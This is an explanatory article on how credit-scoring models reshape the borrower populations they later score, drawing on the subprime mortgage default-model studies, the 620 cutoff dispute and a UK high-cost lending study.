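# Performative effects of credit-scoring models: how lending decisions change the borrowers who are later scored

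## How credit scores are built and used, and how their use can change the data

A credit score is a number that ranks people by their predicted chance of default, which means failing to repay as agreed. A lender may compute it, or it may come from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from many lenders. Both use a scoring model, a statistical rule that turns a person's data into a score or a probability of default. Most models count a debt as in default if it becomes 90 days or more overdue within a set period. Lenders use scores to decide whom to accept, how much to lend and at what interest rate.

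Lending decisions affect the data used in later credit scoring. They determine whose repayment a lender can observe, can make a loan easier or harder to repay, and add entries to the credit records used to calculate later scores. After a few years of use, a lender is evaluating its model on a population that the model helped to shape. The size and direction of these effects vary considerably between types of lending.

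### From past loans to a score

Large retail stores and finance companies began scoring applicants in the late 1950s, and by the end of the 1970s most of the largest US banks and card issuers did too. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes building a model from a sample of past accounts, using two snapshots of each credit record, usually taken 18 to 24 months apart. The earlier snapshot supplies the predictors, and the later one supplies the label, which records whether the person defaulted. VantageScore, which the three national US bureaus developed together, was built from about 15 million files. Its builders took the predictors from June 2003 and the outcomes from June 2005, according to the report.

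Model builders choose the exact label. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, used the label they attribute to conventional models, a delinquency of 90 days or more on any debt in the following eight quarters. In their sample of US credit files, 18.4 percent of consumers met this definition. Defaults are much rarer in many loan books, so builders often oversample bad accounts. A traditional rule of thumb is to include at least 1,500 bad accounts.

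From the earlier snapshot the builder constructs variables that the trade calls characteristics. One is credit utilization, the balance a person owes divided by the most they may borrow, which the builder might cut into ranges: below 50 percent, 50 to 90, above 90. A logistic regression then finds the weights that best separate repayers from defaulters:

log((1 − p) / p) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability of default, the x's are the characteristics and the b's are the weights. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of repayment, so odds of 19 to 1 correspond to a default probability of 5 percent. The builder turns the weights into points, adds up each person's points, and rescales the total to a familiar range, keeping people in the same order. Fair Isaac's most common FICO score runs from 300 to 850, and a higher number means lower risk. A typical model of this kind uses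 only eight to fifteen characteristics. Newer models can be much more complex, but they use the same two snapshots and label. For example, Albanesi and Vamossy combined a neural network with boosted decision trees and used 79 variables.

A bureau score uses only what is in a person's credit record and usually predicts trouble on any of their accounts. A lender's own model can add facts from the application, such as the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and can predict repayment of one product. Because many lenders use the same bureau score, an entry that one lender causes in a bureau record changes the score that every other lender sees.

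The lender sets a cut-off score, refuses applicants below it or sends their cases to a person, and sets prices and credit limits by score for those above it. PaymentsJournal's *How Does Credit Risk Affect Loan Approval and Pricing?* reports, using figures from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, that US credit card issuers approved 13 percent of applicants in the lowest score tier and 84 percent in the highest. Effective interest rates were 36 percent in the lowest tier and 11 percent in the highest. In Fair Isaac's figures from 2007, about 40 percent of new accounts went seriously bad among people scoring below 520, against less than 1 percent among those at 760 or more. The low scorers probably also paid more for their credit, so this gap reflects any harm the higher price did to their repayment as well as differences between the borrowers themselves.

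### How lenders check a model

Research on this subject often uses two measures of a model's performance, which can give conflicting results. The first, the AUC ("area under the curve"), measures how well the model ranks borrowers by risk. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Albanesi and Vamossy report an AUC of about 0.85 for a widely used US credit score, with a marked drop during the crisis of 2007 to 2009, and about 0.91 for their own model.

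A model is well calibrated if its predicted default rates match the actual rates in each band of scores. If it assigns a 5 percent chance of default to each of 1,000 borrowers, about 50 should default. Suppose a recession doubles everyone's chance of default. The order of the borrowers is unchanged and the AUC may hardly move, but every predicted rate is now half what it should be. A lender that only refuses the riskiest tenth of applicants can tolerate this for a while, but one that sets interest rates from the predicted probabilities will charge too little on nearly every loan.

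Before launch, the builder tests the model on a hold-out sample, a set of accounts not used to fit it. After launch, the lender back-tests the model by waiting for loans to age and comparing its predictions with what happened. With a two-year default window, this takes two years, though early missed payments give some warning. US supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk management in April 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models on the same day, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

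The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is not binding. It describes comparing model outputs with real outcomes, and adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding a model that drifts. It also notes that performance might change because of changes in products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance or market conditions. The model itself can cause a change in clients, but the guidance does not separate that case from the others.

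### Performative effects

A performative effect is a change in the population, or in its outcomes, caused by the use of a model's predictions. In the standard notation, θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, here the weights or points. D(θ), the distribution map, is the population of borrower data and outcomes that results when the model with parameters θ is in use. If lending decisions had no effect on borrowers or on the pool of loans, D(θ) would be the same for every θ, and ordinary statistical methods would be enough.

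The notation shows what a hold-out test misses. Call the old model φ (phi) and the new one θ, and write Risk(θ, D) for the average error of θ on a population D. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split the new model's error in use as follows:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The hold-out test estimates the first term, because the test accounts date from when the old model was in use. Deployment adds the term in brackets, which can be negative. For example, if the lender charges people scored as risky so much that more of them default, the new model's predictions look better in use than they did in the test, and some of that improvement comes from defaults the lender caused.

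D(θ) simplifies lending in at least two ways. It takes the cut-offs and prices as given, although the same score with a stricter cut-off produces a different set of borrowers. In its basic form, it also depends only on the current model, so the same model always produces the same population, whatever came before. In practice, a borrower's past carries over, because bankruptcies and court judgments stay in US credit files for seven or ten years.

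A hypothetical example makes the mechanisms easier to distinguish. Nadia works shifts in a warehouse and wants to borrow $5,000 over three years. The lender rejects anyone whose predicted default probability is above 10 percent. Nadia's was 12 percent under the lender's old model but is 9 percent under its new one, so the lender offers her the loan at 24 percent annual interest.

The selection effect is that the lending rule changes who borrows, and so whose repayment the lender observes. Under the old model, the lender would have had no repayment data on Nadia or anyone like her. Outcomes that a lender sees only for the people it accepts are known as selective labels. Applicants' choices also affect who borrows. A man with the same score might turn down the 24 percent loan because his credit union made him a cheaper offer. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a loan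 market with this response. In the simulation, safer borrowers are more sensitive to price, so a higher rate drives more of them away, and the next model is trained on the riskier group that stays.

The outcome effect is that the lender's decision changes whether the same person repays. At 24 percent Nadia owes about $196 a month; at 12 percent she would owe $166. If her employer cuts her hours, the extra $30 may make her miss payments. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) describe this case and suggest that a model could predict default conditional on the interest rate. That would help, provided the lender's data contain similar people at different rates. A loan may also make Nadia more likely to repay if she uses it to clear a card that charges 30 percent. A refusal also has an outcome effect, since it can change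 whether she keeps up with her existing debts.

The input effect is that using the score changes the data from which it is computed. Some of this happens without any effort by Nadia. Her application leaves an inquiry in her credit record for up to two years, and the loan appears there as a new account. Fair Isaac has attributed about 10 percent of the FICO score's predictive accuracy to new credit and about 30 percent to indebtedness, so her score can change before her first payment is due. Her record then also includes every payment she makes or misses.

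The other part comes from borrowers who react to how they are scored. Nadia reads that utilization counts and pays her card down the week before she applies. Where the money came from determines whether she is a better risk or only looks like one. Model builders have already had to respond to behavior of this general kind. Many scores now treat several similar inquiries within about two weeks as one, so that shopping around for a rate does not look like desperation. In a July 2026 survey of 2,078 US adults for FICO (2026), 84 percent called maintaining or improving their score a priority for the coming year, but 55 percent wrongly believed that carrying a small card balance helps. Because people act on what they believe about the model, the input effect is hard to predict from the model's actual weights.

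These effects combine in Nadia's case. The new model brings her into the pool of borrowers, and the price of her loan makes her more likely to miss a payment. If she misses one, it goes on a record that other lenders see, and she has a lower score when she next applies elsewhere.

### Outside change

Borrowers and repayment also change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a recession or a change in the law. On a monitoring chart, this outside change can look identical to a performative effect. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, a lender expected 8 percent of borrowers in one score band to default, but 11 percent did.

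| What happened | Borrowers in the band | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the prediction held | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| Selection effect: a higher price drives away 300 safe borrowers, 3 of whom would have defaulted | 700 | 77 | 11% |
| Outcome effect: larger installments push 30 more borrowers into default | 1,000 | 110 | 11% |
| Input effect: 600 riskier people lift their scores into the band, and 96 of them default | 1,600 | 176 | 11% |
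| Outside change: a recession pushes 30 more borrowers into default | 1,000 | 110 | 11% |

The number of borrowers is some evidence of selection and input effects, though in real lending advertising and competitors also change it. The outcome effect and the recession match in every column but call for opposite responses. A lender that blames a recession will probably raise prices to cover its losses, and if the installments caused the defaults, the higher price adds to them.

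Real credit data contain both kinds of change at once. The clearest recent outside change in the United States came from student loan policy. Lenders did not report missed payments on federal student loans between March 2020 and January 2025. When reporting resumed, about 7.1 million borrowers had a new delinquency recorded, and their scores fell by an average of 62 points, according to FICO's spring report (2026).

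The evidence on personal loans is harder to interpret. People scoring above 700 took 30.8 percent of new US personal loans in April 2019 and 38.6 percent in April 2026, while the share going to people below 600 fell from 29.9 to 21.4 percent. Delinquency stayed flat over the last year of that period. FICO acknowledges that the flat rate partly reflects where lenders have concentrated their lending, but says the shift may come from demand among high scorers rather than stricter lending. Missed credit card payments rose to a historic high in early 2024. The CFPB's *The Consumer Credit Card Market* (2025) cites the agency's earlier research, which traced part of the rise to a period of looser lending standards. A chart of delinquency rates cannot show how large that part was, because it has no comparison group of similar people whom lenders treated differently.

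### Where the idea comes from

Economists worried about this long before anyone scored borrowers by computer. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true if outcomes respond to it continuously, without jumps. Goodhart's law, which Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975 about monetary policy, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once an authority uses it for control. The broader Lucas critique, from Robert Lucas's 1976 paper, holds that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust to the new policy. A lender's cut-off is a policy in this sense. Kehrenberg and colleagues warn against treating performative prediction as just a new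 name for Goodhart's law, since the population can change without anyone manipulating a measure, as in the case of Nadia's $196 installment.

The term "performative" comes from sociologists of finance. According to *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), Michel Callon argued in the 1990s that economic theories help create markets, and Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo showed in 2003 how a formula for pricing options shaped the behavior of the traders who used it. MacKenzie later distinguished between models that people merely use, models that change what people do, and models that make the world more like their description of it. A model that predicts defaults would belong to the last group if the high loan prices based on its predictions caused those defaults.

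Juan Perdomo and three colleagues restated the idea for machine learning in 2020. Their opening example is a bank that predicts default and charges risky customers more, which makes them more likely to default. They used D(θ) to denote the population that results from using a model with parameters θ, and called a model stable if it is the best fit to the population its own use produces. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence the data, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

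Most of the machine-learning papers that followed use lending as an illustration. *Performative Risk Control* (2025), *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) and *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) start from the same public credit dataset, released for a 2011 Kaggle competition, and simulate the borrowers' reaction. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) generates 100,000 artificial people from FICO data, and *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) uses simulated credit records that combine changes caused by the model with changes from outside causes.

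Such experiments can show that a method fails when borrowers react in a given way. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, for instance, prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90 percent of the time fall well short of that rate as simulated borrowers manipulate their data more strongly. But the researchers choose how strongly the simulated borrowers react, so the results don't show how strongly real borrowers respond. Evidence on that comes mostly from economists, who search loan files and credit bureau records for situations in which similar people received different decisions.

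## Default models for US subprime mortgages, 1997 to 2006

Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with recent trouble on their credit records. A default model fitted on US subprime mortgages from the late 1990s predicts a two-year default rate of about 8 percent for loans made in 2006, but the actual rate was about 33 percent. Falling house prices account for a large part of the gap. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that lenders caused another part. As lenders sold more of their loans to investors, they stopped collecting information that was not in the model's data. Borrowers with a given credit score then became worse risks than earlier borrowers with the same score.

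The economists published a revised version of the study in 2015. The yearly figures below come from the 2009 working paper.

### Why lenders stopped checking

A lender securitizes mortgages by selling them into a large pool, which pays for them by issuing bonds backed by the borrowers' payments. The bondholders bear most of the losses if borrowers default. Lenders securitized about 30 percent of new subprime mortgages in 1997 and almost 85 percent in 2006.

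Investors see only the hard information that the lender can document and pass on, such as a credit score, a tax return or the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value). Soft information is anything a third party cannot verify. For example, a loan officer might learn in conversation that an applicant's employer is about to cut jobs, or might suspect that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house.

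A model fitted on loans from a lender that uses soft information can underpredict defaults for a lender that doesn't. Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same credit score and the same loan-to-value ratio, but 900 have a 10 percent chance of default, 100 have a 50 percent chance, and only an interview can tell them apart. A lender that interviews everyone and refuses the risky 100 would expect 90 defaults among 900 loans, or 10 percent. A lender that skips the interviews and lends to everyone would expect 140 defaults among 1,000 loans, or 14 percent. A model fitted on the first lender's loans would predict 10 percent for both.

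Suppose an interview costs $300, and a lender loses an average of $20,000 on each risky loan it keeps and earns $3,000 on each one it sells. A lender that sells 30 percent of its loans, without knowing in advance which ones, expects to lose 0.7 × $20,000 − 0.3 × $3,000 = $13,100 on each risky loan. One interview in ten finds a risky applicant, so the average interview saves $1,310. If the lender sells 85 percent of its loans, the expected loss on a risky loan drops to $450. The average interview then saves $45, which is less than it costs, so the lender stops interviewing.

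This can happen even when investors know that lenders have stopped gathering soft information. In the theoretical model of Rajan and colleagues, these investors pay less for every loan with that score. Lenders still have little reason to start again, because a careful lender cannot prove its care and gets the same price as a careless one. In the model, lenders gather soft information only if the share of loans they sell is low enough. Letting them choose which loans to sell doesn't solve the problem, since they would keep the good ones and sell the rest.

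The theory also predicts that a default model's errors will be largest for people with low scores and small down payments, and for people who had not documented their income. An interview adds little information about someone with a high score and a large down payment, so lenders would not have paid for one even if they had kept every loan.

### What happened to interest rates

Soft information is missing from the data, but its use affects interest rates. If loan officers adjust their offers after meeting borrowers, people with the same credit score will pay different rates. Rajan and colleagues measured how well the credit score and loan-to-value ratio explained the variation in interest rates on each year's new loans. The share of variation explained (R²) was 3 percent in 1997, 14 percent in 2000, 32 percent in 2003 and 50 percent in 2006.

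The spread of interest rates among borrowers with the same score also narrowed. The standard deviation for scores from 500 to 599, which averaged 2.2 percentage points, shrank by about 0.15 points a year, and for higher scores by about 0.05 points a year. This is some evidence against a rival explanation that selling loans lowered lenders' funding costs and let them accept riskier borrowers. In that case, lenders would have charged the riskier borrowers more, and the spread would have widened.

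Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) report that interest rates became worse predictors of default as securitization grew. This is evidence against the explanation that lenders relied more on credit scores because the scores became more accurate over the decade, since more accurate scores should have made interest rates better predictors.

### The default model

The main test used loans for first-time home purchases, from a database that covered over 90 percent of securitized subprime mortgages by 2006. Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on 267,511 loans made between 1997 and 2000 to predict default within 24 months. The predictors were the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan, any penalty for early repayment, and whether the borrower had documented income and assets. They then applied the model, with its weights unchanged, to loans made from 2001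 to 2006.

The table gives their results in percent, with gaps in percentage points. The predicted rate is the actual rate minus the reported gap. For the last two columns, they refitted the model each year on all earlier loans, separately for borrowers with full documentation and those with little or none.

| Year of loan | Predicted by 1997–2000 model | Actual default | Gap | Gap after refitting, full documentation | Gap after refitting, low documentation |
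|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 2002 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2003 | 6.9 | 11.9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 2004 | 6.1 | 13.9 | 7.8 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| 2005 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 14.7 | 5.9 | 10.6 |
| 2006 | 7.7 | 33.2 | 25.5 | 9.8 | 20.1 |

The predicted default rate halved between 2001 and 2004, partly because borrowers appeared less risky, with their average credit score rising from 611 to 639. Actual defaults also fell until 2003, so a lender watching only the default rate would have seen no sign of a problem. Some of the early gap between predicted and actual defaults may have come from the general fall in mortgage rates in the early 2000s. The model predicts more defaults when interest rates on loans are higher, so the fall in rates probably made some borrowers appear safer than they were.

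The model also got worse at distinguishing borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid. Its pseudo-R², a rough measure of this ability, fell from 7 percent on the loans used to fit the model to about 3 percent on 2001 loans and 1 percent on 2006 loans. Scaling up every prediction would have corrected the average prediction but not this decline. As the theory predicts, errors were larger for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios. Among 2006 loans, errors were about a third smaller for borrowers whose scores were 70 points higher.

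Refitting each year reduced the overall gap from 14.7 to 8.3 points for 2005 loans, and from 25.5 to 15.1 points for 2006 loans. No lender could have done even this well at the time, because the refitted model for 2006 used the 24-month outcomes of loans made in 2005, which were not complete until 2007.

### Comparisons that test the explanation

A borrower with full documentation has given the lender proof of income and assets, so the lender loses less information by skipping the interview. In 2001 and 2002 the refitted models did about equally well for both groups. By 2006 the gap between predicted and actual default rates was 20.1 points for low-documentation loans and 9.8 points for the others. The two kinds of borrower lived in much the same places. About 82 percent of the ZIP codes with the most loans of one kind were also among those with the most of the other, so differences in local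 house prices or unemployment are unlikely to explain much of the difference between the groups. But low-documentation borrowers may have been more vulnerable to the same shock, perhaps because more of them had unstable incomes. The 9.8-point gap for fully documented loans is also large, and lost soft information explains it less easily.

Rajan and colleagues also ran a placebo test on years when securitization was still low. A model fitted on low-documentation loans from 1997 and 1998 missed the default rate on 1999 loans by 0.9 points. With the 1999 loans added, it missed the rate on 2000 loans by 1.0 point. Neither error differed significantly from zero, so predicting a later year does not by itself explain the model's failure. But many things besides securitization changed after 2000, and the placebo test cannot separate their effects from those of securitization.

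Falling house prices are the most serious rival explanation. A borrower who loses a job can usually sell the house to clear the debt if its price has risen, but may be unable to if the price has fallen. The economists point out that the national house price index did not fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007. Loans made in 2004 or before had completed their 24 months by then, yet the model's predictions were already off by 7.8 points for 2004 loans.

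For later loans, they gave the refitted model each state's actual house-price growth over the following two years, which nobody could have known when the loan was made. The gap fell from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006 loans. They conclude that about half the error remains; the exact shares are 59 percent for 2005 and 40 percent for 2006.

Some of what remains could still be the effect of house prices. A state average understates the fall in the neighborhoods where prices fell most. The model's estimate of how prices affect default also comes mostly from years when prices rose, and a 10 percent fall may increase defaults far more than a 10 percent rise reduces them.

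Borrowers might also have inflated their credit scores before applying, so that a score of 600 meant less in 2006 than it had in 1998. The economists checked this with separate data that followed borrowers' scores after the loan, because an artificial gain should soon fade. Some borrowers' scores did drop within a year, but this happened more often to high scorers, whereas the default model's errors were largest for low scorers. The drops did not differ between low- and full-documentation borrowers.

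A more basic weakness is that the study has no figures on how many loans each lender sold. Its evidence on securitization is that the share of loans sold and the model's errors rose over the same years. The database contains only loans that lenders sold, so even the "before" group consists of securitized mortgages, and the study never compares sold loans with kept ones. The theory allows for securitized loans in the "before" group, because lenders in the 1990s did not know which loans they would keep.

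### Default models after 2008

If securitization made the models less accurate, their accuracy should have improved once securitization declined. About 42 percent of new first mortgages in 2006 went into pools sold to private investors, a market that largely disappeared around 2008. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, used data on millions of US mortgages of all kinds made between 2004 and 2016. They fitted a model to each year's loans and used it to predict defaults among loans from every other year. They counted a loan as in default if, within 24 months, it was 90 days overdue, the lender wrote it off, or the borrower entered bankruptcy or foreclosure.

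Their model fitted on 2006 home-purchase loans predicted 37 percent too few defaults among 2007 loans. Adding the actual future path of house prices, mortgage rates and unemployment reduced the shortfall to 12 percent. A model fitted on 2009 loans predicted 42 percent too many defaults among 2015 loans, even with the actual future values of those variables included. The researchers also tried a random forest, a machine-learning method that can fit much more complicated relationships, but it usually did worse than logistic regression.

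Kiefer and Mayock therefore find the securitization account unsatisfying. They attribute the failures to a changing economy, in which the same score or down payment is followed by different shocks to income and house prices. Their results weaken the argument based on the size of the miss. A model can miss badly without any boom in private securitization, so the 25.5-point miss is little evidence of what caused it.

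The results are weaker evidence against the idea that unrecorded screening matters. Lenders became stricter after 2008. If some of their added checks went unrecorded, a model fitted on earlier loans would predict too many defaults, as happened in 2015. The difference between low- and full-documentation loans also needs an explanation, and a general change in the economy would explain it only if it affected the low-documentation group more.

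### The dispute over a score of 620

A comparison within a single year would avoid most of these problems. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) tried to make one using borrowers with credit scores just above and just below 620. Investors in subprime loans followed a rule of thumb to be cautious about scores below 620. Borrowers who score 619 and 620 are almost identical, but a lender could more easily sell the loan of the borrower who scored 620. If being able to sell loans easily makes lenders careless, borrowers just above 620 should default more often than those just below it, despite their slightly better scores.

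They did default more. Keys and colleagues found the effect only in loans where soft information matters, and concluded that securitization had weakened lenders' screening.

Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accept that the jump exists but trace it to a different rule. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from US lenders, had told lenders to use the cut-off. In a 1995 letter, Freddie Mac asked for a basic review of borrowers scoring above 660, a comprehensive review between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed review below 620. Both companies then built the cut-offs into underwriting software that most lenders used, even for loans they meant to keep. The software was more likely to refer an applicant to a human underwriter at a score of 619 than at 620. Lenders could still sell loans below 620 to both companies.

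Bubb and Kaufman explain with a short calculation why a sharp cut-off makes sense. Suppose an applicant has a chance x of repaying, checking costs c for each dollar lent, and a check exposes a future defaulter with probability s. If defaulters pay back nothing, checking saves (1 − x)s per dollar on average, so it is worth its cost only when

x < 1 − c/s

With c at 1 cent and s at 20 percent, the lender should check only borrowers whose chance of repaying is below 95 percent. Unchecked borrowers just above that cutoff default at a rate of about 5 percent, compared with about 4 percent for checked borrowers just below it, because the check removes a fifth of the defaulters. This jump in the default rate at the cutoff appears even if the lender keeps every loan.

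The two explanations differ on whether the chance of selling a loan also jumps at 620. Keys and colleagues relied mainly on a database of loans that lenders had already sold, which cannot be used to test this. Bubb and Kaufman used records that include loans lenders kept, and counted a loan as in default if it was at least 61 days overdue at any time in its first 36 months. Among loans from 2003 to 2007 small enough for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate jumped by 3.3 percentage points at 620, from 23.2 percent, while the share of loans sold changed by −0.6 points. Among larger loans, which the two companies could not buy, the default rate jumped by 3.4 points and the share sold rose by only 2.0 points, from 80.7 percent. Lenders still followed the cut-off in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had closed.

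Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) replied in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* with data on both sold and kept loans. They reported that securitization did affect the screening of low-documentation subprime loans, through both the share of loans sold and the time a lender had to hold a loan before selling it. They had earlier objected that Bubb and Kaufman diluted the jump in sales at a score of 620 by mixing two separate markets, one served by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and one by private buyers. Bubb and Kaufman answered that the markets overlapped, since at least 18 percent of the loans in their sample of smaller mortgages had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also objected to studying low-documentation loans alone, because how much paperwork to demand is itself a screening decision and the share of low-documentation loans also jumps at 620.

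Bubb and Kaufman have the stronger argument. Lenders had written instructions to check borrowers more carefully below 620, so the jump in defaults at that score cannot isolate the effect of easier loan sales, even in a market where sales did jump. Rajan and colleagues cited the 620 result as additional evidence against the cheaper-money explanation, so their account loses that support. It isn't refuted, because their main tests do not use the cut-off.

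### Whether this counts as a performative effect

No one used the model that Rajan and colleagues fitted to loans from 1997–2000 to make lending decisions. They built it afterward to resemble the models rating agencies used, so its use cannot have caused its errors. In the subprime market, the scoring formula could have stayed the same throughout while lenders sold more loans and changed their conduct. In their theory, outside factors determine the share of loans sold, and they present the result as a case of the Lucas critique. On a strict reading, then, growing investor demand was an outside change that made an old model obsolete.

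The subprime boom is a plausible but unproven example of a performative effect. Selling a mortgage gives a lender less reason to collect soft information, because the buyer prices the loan by credit score and a few other reported facts. If this theory is right, pricing by score changed who received loans at each score, which is a selection effect. Rating agencies also used models based on hard information to estimate defaults when they rated the bonds, and in November 2007 Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on no-documentation loans by about 60 percent. But loan sales and pricing by score grew together, so we cannot tell from the data what effect either would have had without the other.

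The jump at a credit score of 620 is a clearer example, although it is much smaller and the researchers who found it were looking for something else. Both sides of the dispute agree that lenders treated applicants differently on either side of a cutoff score, and that defaults rose where lenders checked less. A second jump, of 2.1 points, appears at 660, the other cutoff in Freddie Mac's letter. The cutoffs came from how lenders and investors used the score, since applicants themselves do not change abruptly at 620 or 660.

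A new model fitted to these loans will underestimate the risk of applicants with credit scores below 620 in general, because the borrowers below 620 in the data had passed a closer check. If a lender relies on the model and drops the check, more borrowers below 620 will default than the model predicts.

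## High-cost loans in the UK that lowered borrowers' credit scores

Taking out a loan adds an entry to the borrower's credit record, and other lenders may treat some kinds of loan as a warning sign. Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania (2020), in *High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness*, studied this effect with data from a UK lender that charged very high interest. They found that borrowing from this lender lowered applicants' credit scores and reduced their later bank credit, although it did not change how well they repaid their debts. Neither fell for applicants whom lenders already saw as high risk.

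Liberman and colleagues published the study in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2021. The estimates below come from an April 2017 draft, *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation*, which describes the lender and the method in detail. The published study reached different conclusions about repayment and bank credit, which replace those in the draft.

### The lender

The lender ran 23 stores in England. A typical first loan was £200 for six months, and the average annualized interest rate was above 700 percent. Applicants earned £553 a month on average. About 35 percent of first loans fell at least a month overdue, and the lender topped up 42 percent of them with a further loan.

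High-cost loans appear on UK credit records. US payday lenders generally do not report to the main credit bureaus, so other lenders there usually cannot see similar loans.

Nearly all the loans in the study were made before January 2015, when the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, capped the price of such loans. Under the cap, interest and fees together cannot exceed the amount borrowed, according to the FCA's *price cap research*. High-cost lending has since shrunk or almost disappeared, as the Centre for Social Justice's *Beyond the Tipping Point* (2025) describes.

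### Lenient and strict loan officers

Liberman and colleagues relied on the chance assignment of applicants to loan officers, because comparing borrowers with refused applicants would be misleading when the lender tried to refuse the worse risks. Among applicants of the same nationality who came to the same store in the same week, chance decided which officer each one saw. (Nationality mattered because the lender matched applicants with officers who spoke their language.) Officers could not change the terms of a loan, but they could approve or refuse it, and some approved more applicants than others.

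The economists started with 285,043 applications and kept 51,355 first-time applicants who had applied in person. They measured an officer's leniency as the officer's approval rate that month minus the store's approval rate, leaving out the applicant in question. Applicants whose officer was 10 percentage points more lenient were about 2.2 points more likely to take a loan. By the end of that quarter their credit scores were about 0.10 percent lower on average. If leniency affected scores only through the extra loans, the effect of one loan is

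change in average score ÷ change in the share who take a loan = −0.10% ÷ 0.022 ≈ −4.7%

The assumption is plausible here because applicants met the officer only once, and UK law barred officers from giving them financial advice. Before they applied, applicants who saw lenient officers also had about the same scores as those who saw strict ones.

### Applicants who already had poor scores

A loan at 700 percent interest could damage a borrower's finances because the repayments strain the household's budget or because the entry on the credit record puts off other lenders. *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation* (2016), an earlier draft, explains how applicants with very poor scores help to separate these effects. High interest should hurt them at least as much as anyone else, but the entry should make little difference because lenders already consider them bad risks.

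The drafts attribute this second point to Bayesian updating, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. In terms of odds, the rule is

new odds of default = old odds × (share of defaulters who take such a loan ÷ share of repayers who do)

On a scale built from log odds, as many credit scores are, a ratio of 2 would lower every borrower's score by the same number of points, wherever it started. The loan's effect on the score disappears for low scorers only if the ratio is close to 1 among them. That could happen if most low scorers already use expensive credit, or if their records already contain defaults that are more informative to lenders than another loan would be.

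To test the idea, Liberman and colleagues compared applicants just above and just below a score of 400, the lender's minimum for standard approval. Loan officers did not follow the rule strictly, but applicants just above 400 were about 25 percentage points more likely to take a loan.

### Credit scores, repayment and bank credit

For an applicant with the average score of 539, the immediate fall of 4.7 percent was about 25 points. After a year the fall was 9.5 percent, or about 50 points. Missed payments do not explain the immediate fall, since borrowers were no more likely to be in default that quarter than similar applicants without the loan. Borrowers who did not default on the loan also lost points, and a year later their average score was close to that of borrowers who had repaid nothing.

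The table shows the 2017 draft's estimates of the effect of a loan four quarters after the application. The ranges in parentheses are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the draft's standard errors.

| Outcome | Average applicant | Applicant near a score of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | −9.5% (−16 to −3) | −1.0% |
| Chance of having any account in default | +37 points (−19 to +94) | −13 points (−45 to +19) |
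| County court judgments for unpaid debt | +0.41 (−0.05 to +0.87) | +0.18 (−0.28 to +0.64) |
| Credit checks after applications for credit other than short-term loans | +1.1 (0.1 to 2.1) | +0.6 (−1.3 to +2.5) |

The −1.0 percent has no range because the draft prints the same standard errors for it as for the jump in lending at 400, which looks like a copying mistake. The other rows are weaker evidence of a difference between the two groups than they first appear. For court judgments and credit checks, the estimates for poor scorers are too imprecise to rule out effects as large as those for the average applicant. For default, the range for poor scorers excludes the average applicant's +37 points, but that figure is so uncertain that the two ranges overlap. Poor scorers also differ from other applicants in ways besides their scores. For example, many may have had no bank credit to lose.

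According to the 2017 abstract, the loan led to more default. That claim rested mainly on the estimated effect on court judgments, and the range for that estimate includes zero. The same draft found no increase in default on standard credit, such as bank loans and credit cards. The published abstract reports no effect on repayment, which fits this evidence better.

The draft and the published version also differ on bank credit. In the draft, balances on credit other than short-term loans did not change measurably, even though borrowers applied for more of it. Liberman and colleagues inferred that standard lenders were rejecting these applications. The published version reports a fall in bank credit, so the draft's estimate of roughly zero cannot be used as the size of that fall.

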